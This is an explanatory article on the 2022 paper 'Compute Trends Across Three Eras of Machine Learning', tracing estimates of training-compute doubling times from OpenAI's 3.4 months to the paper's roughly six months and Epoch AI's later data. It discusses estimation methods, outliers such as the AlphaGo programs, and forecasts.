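# "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning": the 2022 paper and the founding of Epoch

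## Training compute and earlier estimates of its growth

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* is a study of how much computation researchers have used to train notable machine learning systems since 1952. Its six authors, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos, worked at different institutions and released it in February 2022. They gathered estimates for 123 systems and found that the computation used to train notable systems had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. The AI company OpenAI had estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months in 2018, and between the two estimates people disagreed about whether the growth was continuing. In June 2022, the six authors and one colleague announced Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that studies such trends.

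### What training compute is

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers until it does its task well, which takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the count of those operations in the final training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. Heim, in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), likens an amount of compute to a distance, since how long the trip takes depends on the vehicle. Some authors count in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP.

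The count leaves out the trial runs in which developers test designs and settings, so the total compute used to develop a system can be much higher. Whether to count fine-tuning after the initial run is also a matter of convention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which covers how regulators use the measure, recommends counting only the large initial run, although fine-tuning can add significantly to what a model can do.

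In *AI and compute* (2018), a post on OpenAI's blog, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez gave the usual reason for measuring training compute. They held that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that compute is "unusually quantifiable" while the other two are hard to track. Heim adds that data and algorithms can differ in many ways, whereas compute is a matter of quantity.

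By 2020, forecasters had good evidence that training compute was related to model performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's error falls as a power law in compute, meaning that multiplying compute by a fixed factor shrinks the error by a fixed factor. The paper studied such trends over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in scale. The result makes compute a decent proxy for progress, but it covers only one family of models and one measure of error, and finding out what a model can do still requires testing it.

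### Doubling times

The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months and 2^(12/d) in a year. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, this growth is a straight line that rises about 3.6/d orders of magnitude a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
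| 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | about 205,000-fold |
| 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | about 1,500-fold |
| 21.3 months | 1.5-fold | about 7-fold |

The top row is OpenAI's figure. The other two come from the 2022 paper, which rounds 5.7 months to "six months" and gives 21.3 months for the decades before 2010. The 2.3-month difference between OpenAI's figure and the paper's 5.7 months compounds over five years to a factor of about 140 in the growth of compute.

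### OpenAI's 3.4 months

Amodei and Hernandez plotted about 15 systems. They chose well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough detail for an estimate. The chart began with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). The system that used the most compute was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that the AI laboratory DeepMind published in October 2017.

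Amodei and Hernandez made the estimates in two ways. When a paper described the network fully, they counted operations. AlexNet's training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image on each pass. They doubled the total because each step is two operations, and tripled it because training runs each example forward through the network and then backward, which takes twice as many operations. This gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. When a paper gave too little detail about the network, they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The two methods often agreed well where both were possible, though Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

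"AI and Compute" found a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is about 18.2 doublings, which would take some 62 months at 3.4 months each, close to the actual gap between the two systems. The figures could have disagreed, since the 3.4-month doubling time comes from the best-fit line through all the points, while the 300,000 compares just two of them. If compute had merely followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

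OpenAI's post originally gave slightly different numbers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day later, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with an 18-month doubling time under Moore's law, which would have produced a 12-fold increase. The chart's caption already gave 3.43 months, so OpenAI's later change to 3.4 only corrected the rounding. Some early commentary uses 3.5.

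Faster chips explain only part of the rise in training compute. Up to 2014, most results came from training on one to eight graphics processors. By 2016, large training runs used 10 to 100, and new training methods then let researchers spread the work across even more. Amodei and Hernandez thought the rise came mainly from people finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They thought this could continue for several more years, because the biggest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

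Their choice of systems matters for the work that followed. An appendix to the post lists important results that needed little compute, including "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, took about 20,000 times as much. The 3.4-month doubling trend therefore described unusually large training runs, and a chart of the most influential papers might have looked quite different.

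In 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues added ten older papers to the analysis, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. They found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law, and then grew much faster. They saw little sign of the "AI winters", the periods when funding and interest in the field fell. OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right for the older papers, because many of them omit details of the computers used.

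### Two readings of the trend

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey estimated how long such steep growth could last. Carey noted that the compute used in the largest training run was growing tenfold about once a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's footnotes invert one of the rates. The range should be about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which makes the projections below a few months too long.) Starting from roughly $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, Carey projected that the cost would reach $200 billion in five or six years. That is 1% of US GDP, about the share spent on the Manhattan Project. A company able to spend $20 billion could keep up for only 3.5 to 4.5 years. Even hardware a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years.

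But before the trend broke, it might reach the amount of compute needed to simulate a human brain from birth to adulthood. Carey took a middling estimate of the speed needed to simulate a brain, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and multiplied it by eighteen years. That makes about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would reach in about three and a half years. This would be enough compute to run a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, if one existed. That is a large assumption, and estimates of the speed needed range widely, from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. AlphaGo Zero had already used enough compute by the lowest estimate, while no budget would be large enough to meet the highest before the trend broke.

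In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018), Ben Garfinkel drew nearly the opposite lesson from OpenAI's chart, which many people had taken as a reason to expect very capable systems sooner. Garfinkel pointed out that people already knew about the progress made from 2012 to 2018 and had only just learned how much compute went into it. If they had underestimated the compute, they had overestimated how much progress each unit of it produced. They had also overestimated how long compute could keep growing. People see it as bad news that spending on drug development rises exponentially while discoveries do not, and Garfinkel saw no obvious reason to treat AI differently.

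This seems right as an inference from the chart alone. The optimistic reading could still hold if there is a threshold like the one Carey described, an amount of compute that can be reached before the money runs out and is nearly enough for broadly human abilities. Garfinkel considered that argument and doubted that anyone could make all its steps convincing at once. Garfinkel and Carey agreed that the trend could not continue for much more than a decade.

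### Had the trend already ended?

In February 2021, Alex Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* argued that OpenAI's trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times from 2015 to 2018, but less than once from 2018 to 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model and the largest run Lyzhov could find, had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Returning to the trend in early 2021 would have required training a model with around 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

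The comments under the post show how much the trend could depend on a single estimate. DeepMind had not published a total for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation had put it at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept the trend roughly on course, but Lyzhov's own figure was 2 × 10²³. The figures differed largely because a DeepMind blog post was ambiguous about whether each of some 600 agents had trained for the whole fourteen days or the agents had taken turns. Lyzhov relied on DeepMind's later journal article. A commenter then lowered his figure to 6 × 10²², because Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold them. The corrections supported Lyzhov's case, but the highest and lowest estimates were a factor of 40 apart.

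Lyzhov's estimate may also depend on its starting point, AlphaGo Zero. That model used an unusually large amount of compute for 2017, and any series that starts with such an outlier looks flat for a while. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* later excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master because they make growth look faster before them and slower afterward.

Heim's series on transformative AI, published in September 2021, used a larger dataset, which Heim was building with Sevilla, Villalobos and others and which then held 57 systems. For the 45 systems from 2012 onward, Heim found a doubling time of 6.2 months, or growth of about 3.8-fold a year. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" reported nearly the same result five months later. For the years before 2012, Heim found a doubling time of 18 months. When Heim limited the data to OpenAI's period,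 from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the doubling time was 3.6 months, so the new dataset could reproduce OpenAI's finding, and the slower growth appeared only when later systems were included.

When readers asked why the estimate had changed, Heim replied under the summary of the series with a guess that the cause was partly a real slowdown and partly different rules for which systems to include. OpenAI had wanted systems that were large for their time. Heim included any system that was important, widely cited or record-setting, which brought in many mid-sized models. Heim declined to interpret the trend any further, and warned that the dataset was incomplete and that most of its numbers were estimates.

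As late as January 2022 the old figure was still in circulation. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, built a forecast on it. Their report, also called *AI and Compute* (2022), has the 3.4-month doubling time continuing "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3", and if it went on, the largest run would cost more than the entire US GDP by 2026. Their other numbers do not fit this very well. They put GPT-3 at 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, and over the seven and a half years or so between the two systems that works out at a doubling about every 4.8 months. They also noted that GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days when the line called for 20,000, and that a slowdown might have begun. (Their shortfall is smaller than Lyzhov's mainly because they measured it on the day GPT-3 came out, and the line kept rising for eight more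 months before Lyzhov wrote.)

At the start of 2022, the compute used to train leading AI systems was doubling every 3.4 months or every six months, or had barely doubled since 2018, depending on the source. Growth might have stopped because money had run short, as Carey expected, or it might only have slowed, or the 3.4-month rate might only ever have applied to a few unusually expensive training runs. OpenAI's chart had about 15 systems and Lyzhov had added seven, which was too few to tell these possibilities apart.

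## How the paper measured compute and dated the deep learning era

Sevilla and colleagues estimated training compute for 123 systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI had plotted. They couldn't cover every machine learning paper since 1952, so they included only what they called milestone models. A milestone model has to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also has to meet at least one test of notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance, or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onward had had little time to collect 1,000 citations, so the team relied on its own judgement for those models.

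"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" drew its candidate models from literature reviews, histories of the field, earlier datasets, lists of highly cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals. Epoch AI's dataset has since grown to more than 3,700 models, and a model can now also qualify by having a million monthly users.

### Estimating the compute of one model

Many papers do not report training compute, so the authors estimated it with the two methods from OpenAI's 2018 post. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide that grew out of this work, explains both. One method is to count operations, which is fairly simple for a language model. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (one of the internal numbers that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The backward pass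 brings the total to about six operations, or 6 FLOP, per parameter per token.

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has the same calculation in an appendix. The calculation leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, because it typically uses less than 10% of the total compute.

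The second method calculates compute from the chips and the training time. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 took 14.8 days to train on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, at a measured 24.6 trillion operations a second per chip. Multiplying these figures gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the first method's result. But the two results may not be independent. Patterson and colleagues list the chip speed and the total FLOP, but not the training time, among the things OpenAI measured. If they calculated the 14.8 days by dividing the total by the speed, the two methods had to agree.

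Outsiders rarely know the measured speed. They know the chip's rated peak, 125 trillion operations a second for the V100, and have to guess the utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak the training run achieved. GPT-3's utilisation was just under 20%. The guide puts it at 25%, perhaps from misreading the 24.6 trillion. The guide recommends assuming 30% for large language models, which would have given 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, about one and a half times the actual figure. In an online summary of the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues say they often assumed 10%, which would have given 1.6 × 10²³, about half the actual figure. When Hobbhahn measured utilisation on a single graphics card, most networks achieved between 30% and 75%. Epoch AI has since adopted 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs.

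For papers that do not name the chip, the guide recommends using the average peak speed of the chips in that year's papers, which Epoch AI calculated from 35 publications. The estimate then depends heavily on the number format. The average for 2018 is 9.4 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers and 110 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so a wrong guess about the format could make the result wrong by a factor of about 12.

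Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be right within about a factor of two, because the two methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7 on the few models where they could use both. Those models were necessarily well documented, so errors for other models could be larger. At least one estimate has since changed a great deal. The 2022 paper lists AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, among the models that set a record for training compute. A later Epoch AI table puts AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a third of the table's figure for AlphaGo Fan, a DeepMind program from two years earlier.

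### From estimates to a doubling time

Errors of this size would be serious for anyone who wanted to know about AlphaZero in particular. They matter much less for the trend. Sevilla and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fitted a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + b·t

Here C is training compute, t is the date in years, and the slope b converts to a doubling time of about 3.6/b months.

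The researchers used a bootstrap to find out how much the slope depended on the particular models in the sample. They drew a random sample from the dataset, with replacement, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted the line again. They did this 1,000 times, each time also multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, with halving as likely as doubling, to allow for errors in the estimates. The middle 95% of the 1,000 results is the paper's confidence interval.

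Even a systematic error of a factor of two in the compute estimates would change the doubling time little, because the fitted line rises by nearly eight orders of magnitude from 2010 to 2022 and a factor of two is only 0.3 of one. If the estimates drifted steadily from exactly right in 2010 to twice the true values in 2022, the doubling time would be off by about 0.2 months. The intervals do not cover bias in the choice of models, because resampling uses only the models already on the list.

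Before fitting the line, the authors removed models with unusually little compute for their time. They compared each model's log compute with that of models published within a year and a half of it, and dropped any more than two standard deviations below the mean. This removed five of the 123 models, often from fields then fairly new to machine learning, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. They kept the high outliers because they were interested in models that pushed the limits of compute. They had first picked the outliers by eye and then set the threshold to match. That is a weak procedure, though it probably made little difference because it removed only five models.

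### Before and after 2010

The results for the first two eras are below. The periods overlap because the paper tests both 2010 and 2012 as the start of the deep learning era.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 |

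The intervals before and after the change are nowhere near each other, so the acceleration does not hang on a few doubtful estimates. (The paper's main table has 5.7 months for 2010 to 2022, with a wider interval of 4.3 to 9.0. That row covers only 72 regular-scale models, meaning it leaves out the very large ones, and the count matches the sample from 2012 rather than 2010.)

Moore's law, with its doubling every two years, falls well inside the interval for the early period. If training compute grew about as fast as chips improved, researchers before 2010 were mostly getting more compute by using better machines rather than many more of them. The match is loose, though, because the estimate uses only nineteen models from a 58-year span, and a doubling time of 18 or 30 months would also fit the interval. After 2010, training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, while Moore's law accounts for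 1.4-fold. Most of the difference has to come from more chips, longer training runs and chips better suited to the work.

Sevilla and colleagues also looked at separate fields and found that compute doubled every 6.0 months in computer vision and every 4.8 months in language. Over ten years, compute would grow about a million-fold at the first rate and 34 million-fold at the second. They found no consistent trend in games, where the scale of projects varies enormously. In Epoch AI's later table, AlphaGo Fan has about 136,000 times the compute of DQN, a DeepMind program for Atari games published less than two years earlier.

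### 2010 or 2012?

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to date the start of the deep learning era to 2010, rather than to AlexNet in 2012, where histories often begin. They argued that the features people associate with AlexNet were already present in 2010: large networks with many layers, training on graphics processors, and better performance than rival methods. They also noted that speech recognition researchers were taking up deep learning by the end of 2009.

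*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) is good evidence for the earlier date. The paper trained big, deep networks with ordinary backpropagation, a method it called "ancient", and beat every published result on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The difference was the hardware, since graphics cards trained such networks more than 40 times faster than standard processors. The paper suggested that such progress might matter more than better algorithms.

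The same reasoning could support an even earlier date. In 2009, researchers at Stanford were training deep networks on graphics processors with more compute than some 2010 networks used. There is still a case for 2012, because sorting 1.2 million photographs is a much harder test than reading digits, and AlexNet's success convinced the rest of the field.

Moving the start of the deep learning era from 2010 to 2012 shifts seven models from the later group to the earlier one. This hardly changes the later group's doubling time, which goes from 5.6 to 5.7 months. The earlier group's doubling time changes more, from 21.3 to 19.6 months, because seven models are a large addition to nineteen. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in the data at either date. The data show that compute growth sped up around then, but the exact year comes from the history of the field.

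### Gaps in the dataset

The analysis could include a model only if someone had published enough information to estimate its compute, and few people did so for much of the early period. Epoch AI's later table lists six notable models from 2008 but has a compute figure for only one.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" notes that adding little-cited papers evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But obscure papers are easier to find if they are recent, so the paper predicts that a larger sample would contain more small models from the later years of each period, making the doubling time before 2010 slightly longer. Some of the models that Epoch AI has added since could have the opposite effect. Two language models from June 2007, which ran on 400 and 1,500 processors, used 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ that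 AlexNet used five years later. The 2022 dataset cannot have included them at those values, because the paper lists AlexNet as a record-setter. Adding two such models near the end of a sample of nineteen could make the early trend noticeably steeper. They also show that a few projects that didn't use deep learning were already using as much compute as early deep learning models.

The choice of which recent models count as notable probably favours large ones. Sevilla and colleagues thought this would make their doubling times too long, since compute seemed to grow more slowly among the largest models. Extra large models at the recent end could equally make the doubling times too short by steepening the fitted trend. Neither effect is visible in their regressions. Leaving out the 21 models with exceptionally high compute for their time still gives a doubling time of 5.6 months from 2010 to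 2022.

The effect of commercial secrecy is harder to check. Companies do not always publish their largest models, and if they had become more secretive by 2022, the dataset would understate recent growth. The authors also favoured academic publications and English-language work, though they doubted that language mattered much.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" counts only the final training run, mainly because papers rarely report the rest of the compute. This lowers every estimate. Patterson and colleagues cite one project in which the exploratory work used about as much compute as the final run. If that ratio were typical and constant, total compute would be double the reported amount and the doubling time would stay the same. If the ratio changed over the years, the trend would change too, but few developers have published the numbers needed to check.

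### Forty million or ten billion?

In their online summary, Sevilla and colleagues write that training compute has grown "by a factor of 10 billion since 2010" and give a doubling time of 5 to 6 months. These figures are inconsistent. Twelve years at 5.7 months per doubling is about 25 doublings, or roughly 40-million-fold growth. Even a doubling every five months would give only about 470-million-fold growth. Ten-billion-fold growth in twelve years would require a doubling every 4.3 months, which is outside the paper's interval for the full sample.

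The larger number probably comes from comparing one of the smallest models of 2010 with the largest of 2021. Epoch AI's later table lists a small network from May 2010 at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October 2021, at 8.6 × 10²³. The ratio is about 2.5 billion, but reading the two points off a chart as 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ would give exactly 10 billion. The largest models of 2021 were also well above the trend line that gives the six-month doubling time.

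## The large-scale era and the revision of OpenAI's figure

Sevilla and colleagues thought that the largest models followed a separate trend, which began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program. They named the years since then the Large-Scale Era. Large companies paid for these models, and the authors presumed that the companies' big budgets had made the separate trend possible. The models' compute doubled only every 9.9 months, with a 95% interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. Compute for regular-scale models kept growing at close to the earlier rate, doubling every 5.9 months from 2016, compared with 5.3 months for all models from 2010 to 2016.

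The paper's abstract says large-scale models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, while its conclusion says they started at 100 to 1,000 times as much. Both can be right, because the gap shrank. The fitted line for large-scale models was about 1,300 times higher than the line for regular-scale models at the start of 2016, but only about 30 times higher by early 2022. If both trends had continued, the lines would have met around 2027. Large-scale models by definition use unusually large amounts of compute, so at least one of the trends had to change before then.

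"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" gives several possible reasons why the largest models grew more slowly. There was a global chip shortage from 2020 to 2022, and in 2021 some graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for three times the list price. Splitting a huge model across many machines is also difficult, budgets are limited, and companies may have kept their largest models secret. The slower growth might also be noise, since the estimate uses only 16 models.

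### Where to draw the line

The authors sorted the models much as they had found the low outliers. They measured how many standard deviations each model's log compute lay from the average for its time, a distance they call the Z-value. A model from late 2015 onward counts as large-scale if its Z-value is at least 0.76. As with the low outliers, they first selected the models by eye and then chose a threshold to fit that selection.

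A commenter on their online summary suspected that they had just taken the most expensive models of each year and given them a new label. The commenter asked why Turing-NLG, GShard and the Switch Transformer, all very large language models, did not qualify. Sevilla replied that the selection was half intuition and half convenience, and listed 13 models that could reasonably go in either category. But Sevilla defended the distinction, arguing that companies had abruptly raised their budgets for a few flagship projects around 2016, and that a single trend that later slowed down would explain that jump less well.

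The authors then added a test of other thresholds to the paper. A cut-off of 0.76 gives 20 large-scale models and a doubling time of 10.3 months. A cut-off of 0.6 gives 26 models and 10.7 months, and 0.54 gives 32 models and 11.6 months. The slower growth therefore does not depend on the exact cut-off.

This doesn't really answer the commenter, because any cut-off will divide the models into an upper and a lower group, whether or not there are two kinds of model. If log compute were normally distributed around a single trend, about 22% of models would have a Z-value above 0.76. The actual share was 20 out of 83, or 24%. A clear gap, with few models between the two groups, would be better evidence, but Sevilla's 13 borderline cases suggest that there was no such gap.

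The remaining argument is about money. The paper cites rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Carey had assumed about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, so these numbers are very uncertain. Spending on this scale was new, but the authors admitted that without inside knowledge they couldn't tell whether the projects were a different category or just continued a trend. In their conclusion they wrote that they were "not confident" in the distinction.

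### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" uses the distinction to explain why its doubling time was so much longer than OpenAI's. An appendix splits the data at AlphaZero, released in December 2017, around the end of the period OpenAI studied. The table gives the doubling times in months, with 95% intervals for all models together.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
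|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) | 5.7 | 10.7 |

In the 2022 paper, growth over OpenAI's period is close to OpenAI's figure, as Heim had found with a smaller dataset. The difference appears only when later years are included. The paper has 31 models for OpenAI's period, about twice as many as OpenAI plotted, so OpenAI's small sample had not caused a large error.

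Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. There may have been one trend that slowed after 2017, or two trends that OpenAI had combined. In the second case, the sudden arrival of very large models near the end of OpenAI's chart would have made growth look faster than it was in either group. They preferred the two-trend explanation because Lyzhov had shown that OpenAI's single trend did not hold after 2017, and because of the jump in funding.

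The paper maintains that separating out the large-scale models is enough by itself to explain the difference between doubling times of 3.7 and 5.7 months, but its own numbers only partly support this. Removing those models from OpenAI's period raises the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, less than half of the way to 5.7. The explanation works only because the interval around the 4.5 months is so wide, from 3.2 to 7.8. Training compute for the large-scale models in OpenAI's period also doubled every 3.0 months, so the fast growth was not just an effect of mixing two slow-growing groups.

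The idea of a single slowing trend has problems too. The change in doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months is small, and the two intervals mostly overlap. Oddly, growth was also faster in each part of the period than in the whole. This can happen because the two trend lines do not have to meet. The earlier line ends at 10²¹ FLOP, and the later one starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A single line through all the points has to include that drop, so it rises more gently than either part.

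The twentyfold drop between the two trend lines in December 2017 does not reflect an actual fall in anyone's training compute. The AlphaGo programs probably raised the end of the earlier line, while many mid-sized models lowered the start of the later one. But the line for regular-scale models, which includes none of the largest programs, also drops about fivefold. Over short periods, the slope seems very sensitive to a few models near the ends, and the 5.7-month figure is more trustworthy mainly because it covers more years.

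### The AlphaGo outliers

Another commenter, replying to the authors' comparison with OpenAI, thought two programs explained most of the confusion. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, had used 22 times as much compute as anything before it. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as that later in the year, and no model used more until August 2021. Programs like these made OpenAI's trend line steeper because they came near its end, but made the large-scale era's trend line flatter because they came near its start.

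One author was sympathetic and replied that leaving out the two programs hardly changed the middle estimate of the slope but greatly reduced the noise. The programs' effect is clearer among the models that set a record for training compute. With both included, the paper's table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months for the record from 2016 to 2022, though the accompanying text gives one year. Without them, the doubling time is 7.5 months and the points lie much closer to the trend line. From 2009 to 2016, the record had doubled every 7.2 months. It may therefore have jumped in 2015 and then grown at about the old rate, without slowing down. But the estimate without the two programs uses only nine models.

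Epoch AI left both programs out of its 2024 update, giving the additional reason that most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. It also left them out of a comparison of Chinese and other models.

How to count those games may matter even more than whether to include the programs. A more recent table from Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰, several hundred times less than the figures debated in 2022. The most likely reason is that the new figures leave out the simulated games. By the new figures, neither program is an outlier, and Google's 2016 translation system used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

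### Should forecasters have doubled their timelines?

The online summary of "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" recommends doubling the timelines in any earlier analysis that relied on OpenAI's result. This is roughly right. Growth of six orders of magnitude takes about 20 doublings, which is 5.6 years at OpenAI's 3.4 months each and 9.5 years at the paper's 5.7 months, or 1.7 times as long. If the 9.9-month figure for the largest models is correct, the same growth in those models would take 16 years, nearly three times as long as at OpenAI's rate.

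The advice holds only if the forecast depends on compute alone. Many forecasts also depend on better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given result, and slower growth in compute doesn't delay that progress. A forecast may also assume that growth stops at a spending limit, as Carey's did. In 2022, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with a six-month doubling time and found that the trend could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how fast hardware got cheaper. A slower trend takes longer to reach the same spending limit, and by then each dollar buys more compute, so developers could eventually afford some amounts of compute that were unaffordable on OpenAI's trend.

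Epoch AI combined these estimates to project the compute used in the largest training runs. It compared the projection with a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used several biological analogies to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system. The projection reached the median of Cotra's estimates, about 10³⁴ FLOP, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. The projection left out progress in algorithms, and Epoch AI stressed that it was extending past trends and not giving its best guess.

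The projection for 2025 was too low. It put the largest training run of that year at about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the top of the interval at 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

### Growth rates since 2022

By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. Compute for these models had grown 4.1-fold a year (90% interval: 3.7 to 4.6), doubling every 5.9 months, so the paper's main result had held up well. The estimate for growth since February 2022 was 4.4-fold a year, but its interval of 1.5 to 11.8 was too wide to show whether growth had changed.

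The separate large-scale trend did not hold up. Epoch AI dropped the Z-value threshold and defined frontier models as those among the ten with the most training compute at the time of their release. This definition needs no judgement about which models look unusual, and changing the ten to any number from 5 to 20 makes little difference. ("Large-scale" now has another meaning as well. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, it refers to any model that took more than 10²³ FLOP, whatever its date.)

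Compute for frontier models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year, a doubling time of 5.8 months. The 2022 paper's doubling time of 9.9 months is equivalent to 2.3-fold growth a year. The old definition also gave a faster rate than that, 3.7-fold, when Epoch AI applied it to the new data, but this figure covers the whole period since 2010.

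Growth among the largest models probably did slow, but much less than the 2022 paper had found. This fits a single slowing trend better than a separate group of very large models with its own slow growth rate. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of them, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters. The exact size of the slowdown still depends on whether the two AlphaGo programs are counted, since including them lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3-fold a year.

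Epoch AI separately divided the growth since 2018 into its sources. The number of chips in a training run grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Their product is slightly less than the overall rate because Epoch AI doesn't have all three numbers for every model.

The latest growth estimates are a little higher. In its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds since 2010, the headline figure is 4.4-fold a year, but the underlying regression gives 4.7-fold, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. All of these rates are close to the six-month doubling time of 2022 and far from OpenAI's 3.4 months.

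### A check from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The table also compares the doubling times by using each one to project training compute forward from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) and Grok 4. The projections are an original calculation, not a published result, and each column compares only one pair of models.

| Doubling time | Predicted for GPT-4 | Predicted for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
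| 5.7 months (2022 paper, all models) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 9.9 months (2022 paper, large-scale) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The 5.7-month rate, the 2022 paper's figure for machine learning as a whole, matches both models almost exactly. It predicted the compute of the largest models much better than the paper's separate figure for them. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at four- to fivefold growth a year, Epoch AI got a similar result of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

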